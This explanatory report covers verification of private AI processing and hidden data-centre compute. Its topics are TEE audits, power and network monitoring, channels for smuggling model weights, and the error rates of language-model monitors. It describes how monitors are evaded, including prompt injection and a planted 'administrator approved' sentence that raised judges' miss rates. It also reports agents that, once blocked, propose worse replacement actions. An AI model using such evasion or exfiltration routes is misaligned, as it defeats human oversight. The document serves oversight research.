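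Weaknesses in AMD's firmware are easier to deal with. Researchers have extracted encryption keys from older versions, and AMD has issued patches. The patches protect WhatsApp users only if the app rejects unpatched machines, so the auditors rated the faulty patch-level check as high severity. AMD leaves its customers to defend against some side-channel attacks.

The GPUs are also physically vulnerable because the NVIDIA H100s that Meta uses don't encrypt their memory or the links between GPUs working on the same model. Meta says tapping the links would be hard because they are so fast and nobody currently sells suitable equipment. That is some protection against a technician with ordinary tools, but very little against a government that can build its own equipment. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt the links.

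To guard against physical attacks, the auditors wanted Meta to document who had handled each processor, prove that every approved one was in its data centres, and fit the machines with tamper-evident seals. Meta now publishes a list of authorized chips, so an attacker can't simply use a chip bought elsewhere. But Meta decides which chips go on the list, and a user can't tell whether anyone has opened a listed chip. In the long run, the auditors would like outsiders to be able to verify the physical protections too.

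### Are TEEs good enough?

In September 2026, Portnoy and Klosowski gave the Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*. End-to-end encryption helps provide mathematical guarantees that a messaging company can't read messages. AI features that run on the company's servers make those guarantees less clear, and they question whether TEEs solve the problem. They are less concerned about AI that runs entirely on the phone.

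*AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a blog post that accompanies an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that confidential cloud computing has shaky foundations, especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta. It says people who want AI in their chats should run it on their own devices.

The audit supports the objection, because a settings file in a data centre or a stolen AMD key could defeat Private Processing but can't undo the encryption between two phones. Meta also concedes in its white paper that the system uses different technology with "different security guarantees". It presents the system as an improvement for tasks that end-to-end encryption can't handle and phones aren't powerful enough to do.

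Gloria Z, who wrote in June 2026 during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is more hopeful. Gloria Z argues that companies want to sell private AI services, so they have a financial reason to fix many of the problems that treaty inspectors would face, and that although TEEs have many flaws, engineers can keep finding and fixing them. Flashbots' *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be* also expects improvement and notes that Signal, a messaging app known for its privacy, already relies on TEEs to help users find their contacts.

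Gloria Z considers the hardware the hardest part to audit. Customers can't check how a chip was designed and manufactured, or who has had access to its keys. Open chip designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra would let outsiders inspect more of the security hardware, and some open designs are already in commercial products. But outsiders still couldn't check what happened in the factory, and they would still have to trust whoever issues the keys. Commercial demand may not produce strong enough protection either, since a company gains little by defending a chat service against a government that can pressure the chip's manufacturer.

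WhatsApp's experience fits both parts of that argument. Meta paid for two audits, fixed most of the serious flaws before launch and later published its list of authorized chips. But in April 2026, more than a year after the main review, Trail of Bits still called full reproducibility a challenge and physical security a broader problem for TEE systems.

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing TEEs with different alternatives. A WhatsApp user can keep messages off Meta's AI servers by not using the feature, so for that user even a well-built TEE adds a risk. The law firm's conversations with an AI company's model are already on the company's servers in readable form, and today the company can secretly widen its search of them by editing one line. If it monitored them in a TEE with a complete measurement, it would need a hardware attack, a software flaw or a manufacturer's help to do the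 same.

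## Data-centre verification: showing that nothing else is running

Even a flawless attestation covers only the machine that produced it, so a data-centre inspector still has to find out what else the owner is running there. The unmonitored second machine that Gloria Z warns about needs no extra hardware, because one server can run several *virtual machines*, which are simulated computers isolated from each other.

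Suppose a company declares that it uses the 10,000 chips in its data centre only to answer prompts with a few approved models, and keeps a log with a hash of every input and output. An inspector can repeat some of the logged work to test whether the entries are accurate and whether the work was allowed. It is harder to test whether the log is complete, because a hidden job has no entry to check.

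No inspector could account for every operation, so Gloria Z treats completeness as an upper limit on undeclared computing. That limit has to be low. If each of the 10,000 chips can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, 1% of them can do 10¹⁷. The strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty is 10²⁴ operations, which a hidden job using that 1% would reach in 10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. With 200,000 chips, 1% would reach the threshold in less than six days. Real programs rarely keep chips at full speed, so the true times would be longer.

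### Measuring the electricity

An electricity meter on the power cable is appealing because every operation uses energy and the meter doesn't depend on chips or software that the owner controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computing such a meter could miss.

The difficulty is that some operations use far more energy than others. On NVIDIA's A100, an older AI chip, the most energy-intensive calculation measured used about 25 times as much energy per operation as the least intensive. Most of the difference came from the number format, since 32-bit arithmetic uses much more energy than 8-bit. The numbers themselves also matter, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors. Even if the inspector confirms that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, each operation could have used from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules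 (trillionths of a joule).

An owner can exploit this range by running the declared work on cheap numbers and spending the saved energy on a hidden job. The meter then shows a total that an honest owner with expensive numbers could also have produced. Let h be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The hidden work, as a share of the same capacity, can't exceed the smaller of these two limits:

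- **Energy:** h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + b
- **Time:** γ × (1 − h)

Here r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation. The term b allows for uncertainty about the power the chip draws apart from computing, and γ is the speed of the hidden operations relative to the declared ones.

For 16-bit declared work and 8-bit hidden work, the measurements give an energy limit of 2.14h + 0.26 and a time limit of 2(1 − h). Both equal 1.16 when h is 0.42. In the worst case, an owner who declared 42% of the machine's capacity could hide more operations than the whole machine could perform in 16-bit arithmetic, because 8-bit operations run twice as fast.

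That worst case combines the most favourable value of every quantity, and perhaps no real program can achieve them all together. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tried an actual attack. They hid work equal to as much as 41% of capacity while using the same energy as an honest run.

The worst case also allows for a hidden job that multiplies only zeros, which would be useless. Parts of a real language model used about five times as much energy per operation. The limit falls to 5.9% if the hidden work is of that kind and the inspector can rerun the declared work on similar chips, observe the clock speed and memory use, and rule out the low power draw of an unloaded chip. But inspectors don't yet have a way to make those observations that a dishonest owner couldn't falsify. Even 5.9% of the 10,000 chips in the example could reach the treaty threshold in about 20 days. The measurements come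 from individual A100s, and Kimpson and colleagues leave open how to extend the limit to a whole data centre.

The calculation is also valid only if the declared work actually ran. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes several ways to inflate a declaration. An owner could log the same job twice, submit code containing calculations that the chips never perform, or declare answers that it can predict without running the full model. Each trick overstates the work the data centre has done and frees chips for something else.

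### Recording what crosses the boundary

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, MIRI working paper, June 2026) proposes that an inspector could watch a data centre's cables instead of its chips, because a hidden training run is of little use if the finished model can never leave the building. The design is for rival governments, each of which may be working with every company in its own country. It doesn't use TEEs, because neither government is likely to trust the other's chip suppliers.

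One request would pass through the system like this:

1. A prompt enters a group of a few hundred chips through a fibre-optic cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A *network tap*, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, hashes everything that passes in either direction without interpreting it.
2. The tap sends only the hashes to the inspector. A glass splitter gives the owner an identical copy of that signal, so the owner can recompute the hashes and check that the tap isn't leaking secrets.
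3. The owner keeps the full traffic, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and writes a list of what each stretch of hashes contains.
4. The inspector picks some hashes at random and demands the traffic behind them. The owner fails the challenge if that traffic is missing or doesn't match its hash.
5. The owner loads that traffic into a sealed group of computers inside the data centre. Separate machines belonging to the owner, the inspector and a third party compare it with the hashes, repeat the computation and look for forbidden uses.
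6. If the machines agree, they release a short verdict. When they find nothing wrong, it could consist of just the hashes they checked.

Repeating the computation requires fast AI chips, which are too complicated for either side to inspect fully. Cankaya proposes having a small, simple computer send the inputs to a fast chip without revealing the answer the owner claimed. Without that answer, a rigged chip can't fake a match, so it has to do the calculation.

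The comparison works only if the same calculation gives the same answer twice. AI chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the answer. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that common software gives repeatable results without slowing down, provided that the person repeating the calculation has the right information, including the batch size (the number of requests the chip processed together).

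A reader of Cankaya's draft objected that keeping all the software repeatable would burden companies so much that they would move their work to unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied with examples of software that already gives repeatable results. The reader accepted this for answering prompts but still thought training was much harder to repeat. This is a serious gap because many proposed treaties focus mainly on forbidden training.

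The taps also have to cover every route by which data could leave. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of the outer perimeter, the taps' cabling, everyone who enters, and any suspicious radio signals or sounds from the servers. Inspectors would also examine random samples of the splitters and sensors. The target cost of all this is less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%, but this isn't an estimate because nobody has built the complete system.

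### How much information could slip out?

Taps on the outside cables make it harder for a hidden job to send its results out, but they don't stop it from running. An owner could still try to hide the results in approved traffic. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes a limit on how much could get out this way.

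All traffic passes through the inspector's device, which records commitments to the encrypted data. The inspector then picks an output at random, and the owner must show that an approved computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. The better the prediction, the less hidden information the output can carry. If rerunning the approved model leaves only one possible next word, the owner can't hide a message in that word, but if two words are equally likely, the choice between them can carry one hidden bit.

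The paper suggests three ways to repeat the computation without exposing the owner's secrets. The owner could repeat it inside an enclosure the inspector controls, the inspector could repeat it inside an enclosure the owner controls, or the owner could supply a zero-knowledge proof. The abstract describes a plan for a prototype but gives no measured limit.

The closest measurement comes from *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), which studied an attacker who controls a server and hides a stolen model's weights in the server's ordinary answers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses that work to estimate how much hidden data could pass through a tap. Without checking, each token could carry about 17 hidden bits. When inspectors repeat the computation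 and allow for small rounding differences, this falls to about 0.1 bits per token.

A large data centre could still leak a lot of data at that rate. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden channel would carry 40 million bits a second. Cankaya and colleagues also estimate how much an owner could signal by varying the number of packets (small units of network traffic) or by pretending that equipment has failed.

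| Hidden channel | Estimated maximum | Time to send a one-terabyte model | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choice of words in answers | 40 million bits a second | 2.3 days | Repeat the computation exactly |
| The number of packets in each hundredth of a second | 1,900 bits a second per cable | About 130 years over one cable | Send a fixed number for each connection |
| Pretended equipment failures | About 1,000 bits a day | About 22 million years | Compare with normal failure rates |

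The order in which packets from different conversations leave could carry far more information than the number of packets, so the tap would also have to impose a fixed order. It would overwrite unused packet fields with random numbers that both sides help to generate. All these figures are calculations, because nobody has yet built or attacked the device, and they leave out radio signals and signals sent through the power lines. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold such leaks below a few thousand bits a second than to eliminate them.

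Even the slowest channel in the table would matter if the hidden program's output were short. A thousand bits a day is too slow to smuggle out a model, but it is enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key that the program had recovered. Verifying a ban on secret code-breaking therefore requires a stricter limit on leaks than verifying a treaty against secret training.

### What random checks can find

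If a share p of the recorded outputs breaks the rules and an inspector checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 1%, this gives the 95% chance mentioned earlier for 300 checks. The total number of records hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of them, so an inspector needs no more checks for a billion outputs than for a million.

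By the same formula, if 300 checks find nothing, the inspector can be 95% confident that violations make up less than about 1% of the records. It takes about 3,000 clean checks to bring that down to 0.1%. But Cankaya assumes that a data centre with 200,000 chips handles about 17 billion requests a day, and 0.1% of that is still 17 million.

More checks would help, and they needn't use much of the data centre's computing power. Using published proving times for a model with 13 billion parameters, Cankaya calculates that 100 chips, or 0.05% of the data centre's total, could produce about 11,000 zero-knowledge proofs a day. If every proof succeeded, the inspector could conclude that at most 0.028% of requests involved violations.

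The formula assumes that a check always recognises a violation. If checks miss half of all violations, the chance of finding at least one in 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%. Readers of Cankaya's draft also raised the problem of false alarms. If honest owners regularly trigger alarms, inspectors may learn to dismiss them, and a cheat could hide among the dismissed cases.

The formula also doesn't cover traffic that the taps never recorded. Suppose every recorded output follows the rules while another group of chips trains a forbidden model and sends it out through a cable without a tap. Then p is zero among the records, and three million checks would find no violations, just as 300 would.

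### Looking for work that left no record

An inspector can check for hidden work directly with a *memory wipe*, which leaves it no memory to run in. The inspector fills a machine's memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the machine returns them correctly and fast enough, the data must still be in memory, so no other program can be using that space. The wipe also destroys anything a hidden job had stored there.

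A machine could be set up to cheat by keeping the random data on a neighbouring machine and fetching each piece on demand. Each fetch would take one or two microseconds, compared with 0.07 to 0.2 microseconds from its own memory. That difference should be measurable, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that an outside device can detect it over a network. Filling the working memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and filling their storage drives would take hours. Normal work has to stop during the test, and the result applies only to that moment. A hidden job could resume afterwards if its owner had saved its progress elsewhere.

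*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* takes the narrower approach of ruling out large-scale training without accounting for every other use of the chips. It argues that answering prompts naturally has a property called *compartmentalization*, which frontier training necessarily lacks. This is likely because separate conversations can run on separate groups of chips, while the chips in a large training run have to keep combining their results. The paper proposes protocols that check for this property without revealing the developer's secrets. A developer could then keep serving customers, and a treaty inspector could ignore small hidden jobs that don't amount to training.

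These methods apply only to data centres that the inspector knows about. One reader of Cankaya's draft pointed out that governments would also need a reliable way to track chips, because a country could otherwise do forbidden work at a secret site. Cankaya agreed, but left the problem out of the design because it seemed more political than technical.

### An auditor who keeps coming back

Limiting what leaves the data centre does little to protect the law firm in the earlier examples. If the AI company secretly searched the firm's conversations for union organisers, the answer could be a single "yes", which an employee could read on a screen inside the building. The firm needs to know whether anyone can read its conversations outside the approved pipeline, and that depends on the company's ordinary software and staff.

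The firm and the company could instead hire an outside auditor with wide access to the company's systems. On the first visit, the auditor would trace a conversation from arrival to deletion and list every program, backup and employee account that could read it. The company would close any of these routes it didn't need. The auditor would then set up a narrow automated check, such as a gate that runs the signed procedure and releases only a yes or no.

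The auditor would return regularly to confirm that the gate was still connected to the live system. An attestation can show that the gate is running the approved software, but the gate could still be receiving an old or incomplete copy of the data. The auditor could test for this by sending a marked conversation through the normal service and checking whether it reaches the gate. The auditor would also look for new programs or accounts with access to readable text.

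Nobody seems to have published a price for such visits. The two audits of WhatsApp's Private Processing together took about 175 working days, which gives a rough idea of the initial work. If two auditors then came for two days every month, the visits would add 48 working days a year, plus the time of the company's own engineers. An auditor with wide access might also see the law firm's privileged papers, so both sides would need to trust that person more than they have to trust the automated check. If the company pays the auditor, it may also be able to replace one who finds too many problems.

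The biggest weakness is the time between visits. If the company knows the dates, it can disconnect the gate the day after the auditor leaves and reconnect it the day before the next visit. Surprise visits only partly solve this. Suppose the auditor visits on one random day in each 30-day month and the company disconnects the gate for three days a month. Each visit has a 10% chance of falling on one of those days, so the chance of catching the company at least once in a year is 72% (1 − 0.9¹²).

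The firm can narrow this gap by counting its own conversations. If it sent 20,000 in a week and the gate's signed report lists 19,400, then 600 never reached the gate, and the firm can ask why without waiting for the next visit. But a matching count doesn't show that only the gate received the conversations. The company could also send a copy of each one to another program, and both totals would be 20,000.

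Arms inspectors have sometimes avoided gaps between visits by staying on site. For two decades, American inspectors were posted outside a Russian missile factory, where they X-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile. An auditor stationed permanently at the data centre would notice a disconnected gate much sooner than a visiting one would, but could easily miss an engineer who ran a search for ten minutes and then deleted the program.

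## What an approved run says about the behaviour it monitored

Suppose the auditor never finds a disconnected gate or a second copy of the data. Every conversation from the law firm reaches the TEE, only the signed procedure reads it, and every Friday the AI company receives a valid attestation and the answer "no". The company wants to conclude that nobody at the firm tried to make a biological weapon that week.

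Besides completeness, that conclusion needs four premises:

- **The records are authentic.** They contain what people at the firm typed and what the model answered, under the right names.
- **The procedure detects what the policy's words mean.** The conversations it flags have to be the ones a sensible reader would call attempts to make a biological weapon.
- **Its accuracy holds for this population.** A classifier that works well on students' questions may do badly on lawyers' questions.
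- **People who have read the policy behave as before.** A violator who knows the rules may write differently or use another service.

A gate only partly supports the authenticity of the records. Hashes and signatures reveal changes made to a record after it is hashed or signed, but not who made the request. If a thief used a paralegal's password, the records would attribute the thief's requests to the paralegal and still pass the hash and signature checks.

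The gate can't make the other premises true, but it makes test results more useful. If a researcher finds in March that the classifier catches 90% of violations, an attestation in June is evidence that the company is still running that classifier. Without a gate, the company could publish the results of a good classifier and run a worse one.

How much a "no" tells the company depends on how often the classifier misses. For a single conversation, a clean result multiplies the odds of a violation by

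miss rate ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate).

If a monitor has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, a clean result cuts the odds of a violation to about a tenth. Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe examples in tests by Jin and colleagues, so a clean result from it would only about halve the odds. A clean result from a classifier that always answers "no" leaves the odds unchanged.

### Which rules can a monitor enforce?

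In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. The rule has to be a *safety property*, meaning that any run that breaks it does so at a definite step and can't repair the damage later. Let G be the set of permitted runs. For every run σ outside G, there must be a step i such that

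σ[..i]τ ∉ G for every τ,

where σ[..i] is the first i steps of the run and τ is any continuation.

"Send no message after reading a file" is a rule of this kind. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. It allows everything until the program reads one, then stops the program at the first attempt to send a message. The law firm's output limit works in much the same way. Once the pipeline has opened the conversations, the gate can stop it from sending anything except one yes or no.

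A monitor that observes only the run that took place cannot enforce the rule "The weekly answer must reveal nothing about union organising", because whether a "yes" reveals anything depends on what the pipeline would have answered if the conversations had been different. According to Schneider, a monitor said to prevent such leaks is enforcing a stricter rule, which also forbids some harmless runs. The rule "Send nothing at all" would prevent the leaks, but it would make the pipeline useless. The limit of one bit a week is a compromise that caps the leak without preventing it.

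Even an enforceable rule has to be translated into steps that a computer can recognise. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some hidden deep inside it, and that the definition of "send" must include them all. A definition could easily omit error logs, which are also a possible leak in WhatsApp's system.

Some safety properties are unenforceable because the monitor can't stop the event that breaks them. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a rule against logging in within three minutes of a failure by refusing the login, but it can't enforce a rule that a service must deliver something within three minutes, because it can't stop time from passing. A promise to delete conversations after 30 days has the same problem. The monitor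 can report that the deadline has passed, but stopping the program won't delete the conversations.

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) extends this analysis to safeguards on AI systems, which can stop only the events they control and decide only on what they observe. In the paper's example, an AI agent helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft form and finds it ready. Oma then edits a field, and nothing records the edit. When the agent asks to mark the form as ready, the safeguard receives the same information as it would if Oma had not edited the form, so it must allow the request in both cases or refuse it in both. Further computation on the same records can't reveal the edit, so the safeguard needs another source of information, such as a service that reports changes to the form.

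Their general result is that a safeguard can accept all the acceptable cases and no others only if cases it cannot distinguish never require different decisions. In AI monitoring, this means that if the defence lawyer and the poisoner from the discussion of appeals type identical questions, no classifier can be right about both, however good the model is.

Alglave and Cousot also prove that a safeguarded system follows its policy under three conditions: everything the safeguard accepts has passed its checks, passing the checks implies that the policy allows the action, and the records match what the components did. An attestation helps with the first condition, but the system's designer has to supply evidence for the other two. The proof doesn't establish that the sources are genuine or that the policy is good.

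Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, separates exact rules from rules that need judgement. An assistant that sends emails and payments might have a daily limit on payments to each recipient, a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission, and a ban on emailing personal information to strangers. A program with a reliable clock can enforce the first two exactly, but it can enforce the third only as well as some judge recognises personal information. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents' skills with similarly exact rules about order, such as allowing an action only after a certain check. Policies for AI monitoring seldom consist of exact rules. Recognising attempts to make biological weapons, for example, requires a judge, which will sometimes be wrong.

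### A million conversations

Suppose an AI company monitors 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are violations. Its classifier detects 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other conversations | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

The company gets about 5,090 flags, of which 90 (less than 2%) are correct, and it misses ten violations. A valid attestation confirms that the approved classifier produced these results, but it doesn't make them any more accurate.

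The share of flags that are right is

rp ÷ (rp + f(1 − p)),

where p is the share of conversations that are violations, r is the share of violations detected and f is the false-alarm rate. Better detection hardly helps here, because a classifier that caught all 100 violations would still be right in only 2% of its flags. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 harmless conversations.

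A second check could remove many of the false alarms. If it kept 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, 81 true flags and about 50 false ones would remain, so most of the remaining flags would be correct. However, the company would miss 19 violations instead of ten. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes.

Low precision does the most harm when each flag has consequences. If staff read every flagged conversation, they would open about 5,000 innocent ones to find 90 violations. If the company suspended accounts automatically, it would suspend about 55 innocent accounts for every guilty one, assuming one conversation per account. A mistaken flag does much less harm if it only triggers another automated check inside the TEE.

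### How accurate are language-model monitors?

Most tests published in 2026 had far higher false-alarm rates than the 0.5% in the example. *StepShield* (2026) compared detectors of rogue AI agents on a test set in which 8.1% of the cases were rogue. Its language-model judge caught 95.4% of the rogue cases and flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones. A fixed-pattern detector caught 86% of the rogue cases but flagged 78% of the harmless ones.

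*StepShield* reports that about 60% of the judge's flags were correct when 8.1% of cases were violations, a rate it presents as realistic. That may be realistic for some agents, but it is 810 times the rate in the example, which is 100 violations in a million. At the example's rate, the same judge would raise about 590 flags for each violation it found.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested language models that serve as guardrails, with each model's threshold set to flag at most 10% of harmless activity. When someone had split the misuse into smaller steps, as the thief with the paralegal's password did, Llama Guard 4 caught 83% of cases using its own built-in categories and 89% using the benchmark's list of policies. Qwen3Guard caught 69%. For prompt injection, Llama Guard 4 caught 49% with its own categories and 52% with the benchmark's policies, while Qwen3Guard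 caught 24%. The kind of misuse affected these results much more than the written policy did.

Ray gave 23 language-model judges 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a public set of tests for AI agents, and had each judge score how suspicious they looked. Of the instructions, 97 were ordinary tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. Given a random attacker's goal and a random ordinary task, the best judge scores the attacker's goal higher about 86% of the time and the worst does so 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

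He then set each judge's threshold to keep missed attacks below a chosen limit. With a limit of 10%, a judge based on Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks. With a limit of 5%, the procedure set every judge to block everything. That result probably reflects the small sample more than the judges' ability. The procedure set thresholds using half of the 35 attacks, which is fewer than the 19 examples the standard form of this method needs to guarantee a 5% limit, even for a perfect judge.

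The table applies these error rates to the million conversations in the example.

| Monitor | Violations caught | Harmless cases flagged | Flags for each violation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 0.5% | 57 |
| *StepShield*, language-model judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 590 |
| Llama Guard 4 with the benchmark's policies, split-up misuse | 89% | up to 10% | up to 1,100 |
| Llama Guard 4 with the benchmark's policies, prompt injection | 52% | up to 10% | up to 1,900 |
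| Ray's Gemma-2-9B judge, 10% limit | 99% | 78% | 7,900 |

A company that monitored real customers would choose stricter thresholds than these, so it would get fewer false alarms and miss more violations. Some of the models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The tests are therefore poor predictors of how a frontier model would perform on a company's traffic. But they show that a monitor can score respectably on a test and still be unusable when violations are rare.

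### When the test differs from the job

Error rates can also change sharply from one collection of text to another. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined a detector of hidden instructions in the material that AI systems exchange with outside tools. The detector caught 99.9% of the malicious examples labelled synthetic but only 86% of the original ones. It falsely flagged 3% of harmless texts inside an added wrapper and 20% of original harmless texts. Its overall rates, 95% caught and 12% falsely flagged, therefore depended on how many texts of each kind the collection contained.

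A poor choice of harmless examples can completely hide a detector's false alarms. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) retested a detector that looks for attacks planted in an AI agent's memory and is not itself a language model. The first test had measured false alarms only on sessions in which someone had planted an attack but the agent had not leaked any data. In the follow-up, the detector flagged 41% of 4,160 ordinary harmless sessions with 13 models. It reacted whenever an agent looked something up in its memory before sending a message, which useful assistants also do.

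The law firm could have the same problem with a classifier tested only on ordinary office workers. Before signing, the firm could run the classifier inside a TEE on a sample of its own old conversations and have its staff check the flags. This would measure false alarms well but missed violations poorly, because the sample might not contain any violations and the firm would have to add invented ones.

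The sample would also need to be large. By the formula for an inspector's random checks, ruling out a false-alarm rate above 0.009% with 95% confidence would take about 33,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, allows for this uncertainty by using the pessimistic ends of the measured ranges to calculate the share of flags that would be right. It does this for violation rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Without this allowance, any test with no false alarms would imply that every flag was right. A company monitoring all its customers would need the same calculation for much lower violation rates.

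The wording of the rules is easier to improve. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tested 23 models on 23 written rules about what coding agents must not do, and reports that stating a rule's boundaries explicitly improves detection and reduces false alarms. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the researchers planned some of the comparisons between wordings after seeing earlier results, and a follow-up reused test examples. The study's 1.43 million requests to the models cost about $944, or less than a tenth of a cent each, so the law firm and the AI company could afford to test dozens of wordings before signing one.

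Adding rules also increases false alarms. If 23 rules each had an independent false-alarm rate of 0.5%, about 11% of harmless actions would trigger at least one of them (1 − 0.995²³).

### People and agents react

A monitor that intervenes changes what happens next. Ray ran an AI agent through 949 tasks that included attacks, first without a gate and then with a strict one. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but the gate blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%.

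In a separate comparison of 389 tasks, the strict gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only when the gate was on. With a more lenient gate, those numbers were 29 and 22. Some of this could be chance if the agent behaves differently from run to run, but Ray attributes the new successes to the agent's response to being blocked. An agent that can't take one step proposes another, and the replacement may be worse. Error rates measured on recorded actions don't account for these replacement steps.

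People who read the policy can change their behaviour before the monitor has done anything. Someone who wants help with a weapon might give up, switch to a model without monitoring, or disguise the request. The monitor reports "no" in all three cases, so the report can't distinguish the intended outcome, that the person gave up, from the person having looked for help another way.

### Should the detection rules be public?

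Consent is the best argument for publishing the rules. A law firm can't meaningfully agree to a search if it isn't allowed to read the rules, and a policy against "serious misuse" could cover almost anything. Published rules also let outsiders find mistakes. Shumailov and colleagues' colouring prompt gave two contradictory numbering schemes, which readers can notice because the prompt is public. If a company kept such a prompt secret, its customers would see only the strange results.

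The case for keeping the prompt secret is that it makes evasion harder to practise. If the prompt is public, as in Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring, a violator can test requests on a private copy. If it is secret, the violator has to experiment on the live service, where every failed attempt gives the monitor another chance to catch them. Suppose 40 of the 100 violators in the example read the rules and learn to avoid detection. The monitor would then catch 54 violations instead of 90 and miss 46 instead of 10, while still raising 5,000 false alarms. It would still score 90% on an old test set, so the company might not notice the decline.

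Secrecy protects less than this suggests, because some tricks work even when the attacker doesn't know the rules. Ray added one short sentence to the attackers' instructions, claiming that an administrator had already approved them. He chose the sentence in advance and didn't tailor it to any judge. For eight of 11 judges, the share of attacks missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. Secret rules also tend to leak, and a company that relies on them can quickly lose its protection.

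Publishing a monitoring policy mostly helps careful violators, who may be the most dangerous, because careless ones never read it. A company that mainly wants to catch stolen passwords and clumsy fraud therefore has much less reason to keep its policy secret than one looking for a state's weapons programme. Publishing a detailed list of the warning signs of a weapons programme might also be dangerous because it could teach readers about weapons development.

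The parties could publish the categories of misuse, the limit on what the monitor may report, who receives the reports, and the measured error rates, including the kind of text used to measure them. None of this would help a violator much. The exact prompt, the threshold and the test examples would go only to a reviewer chosen by the law firm, who would check that they matched the published categories and sign their hash. The firm's own staff wouldn't see them, because the violator may be one of the partners.

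Under this arrangement, the firm relies on the reviewer's judgement, much as iPhone users would have relied on the organisations that approved Apple's secret list. If the company published each prompt after retiring it, the firm could check that judgement later. If a prompt from last year had included a search for union organisers, the firm would find out and could hold both the company and the reviewer responsible. An old prompt also gives some clues about its replacement, so the company would have to change more than a few words before publishing the old one.
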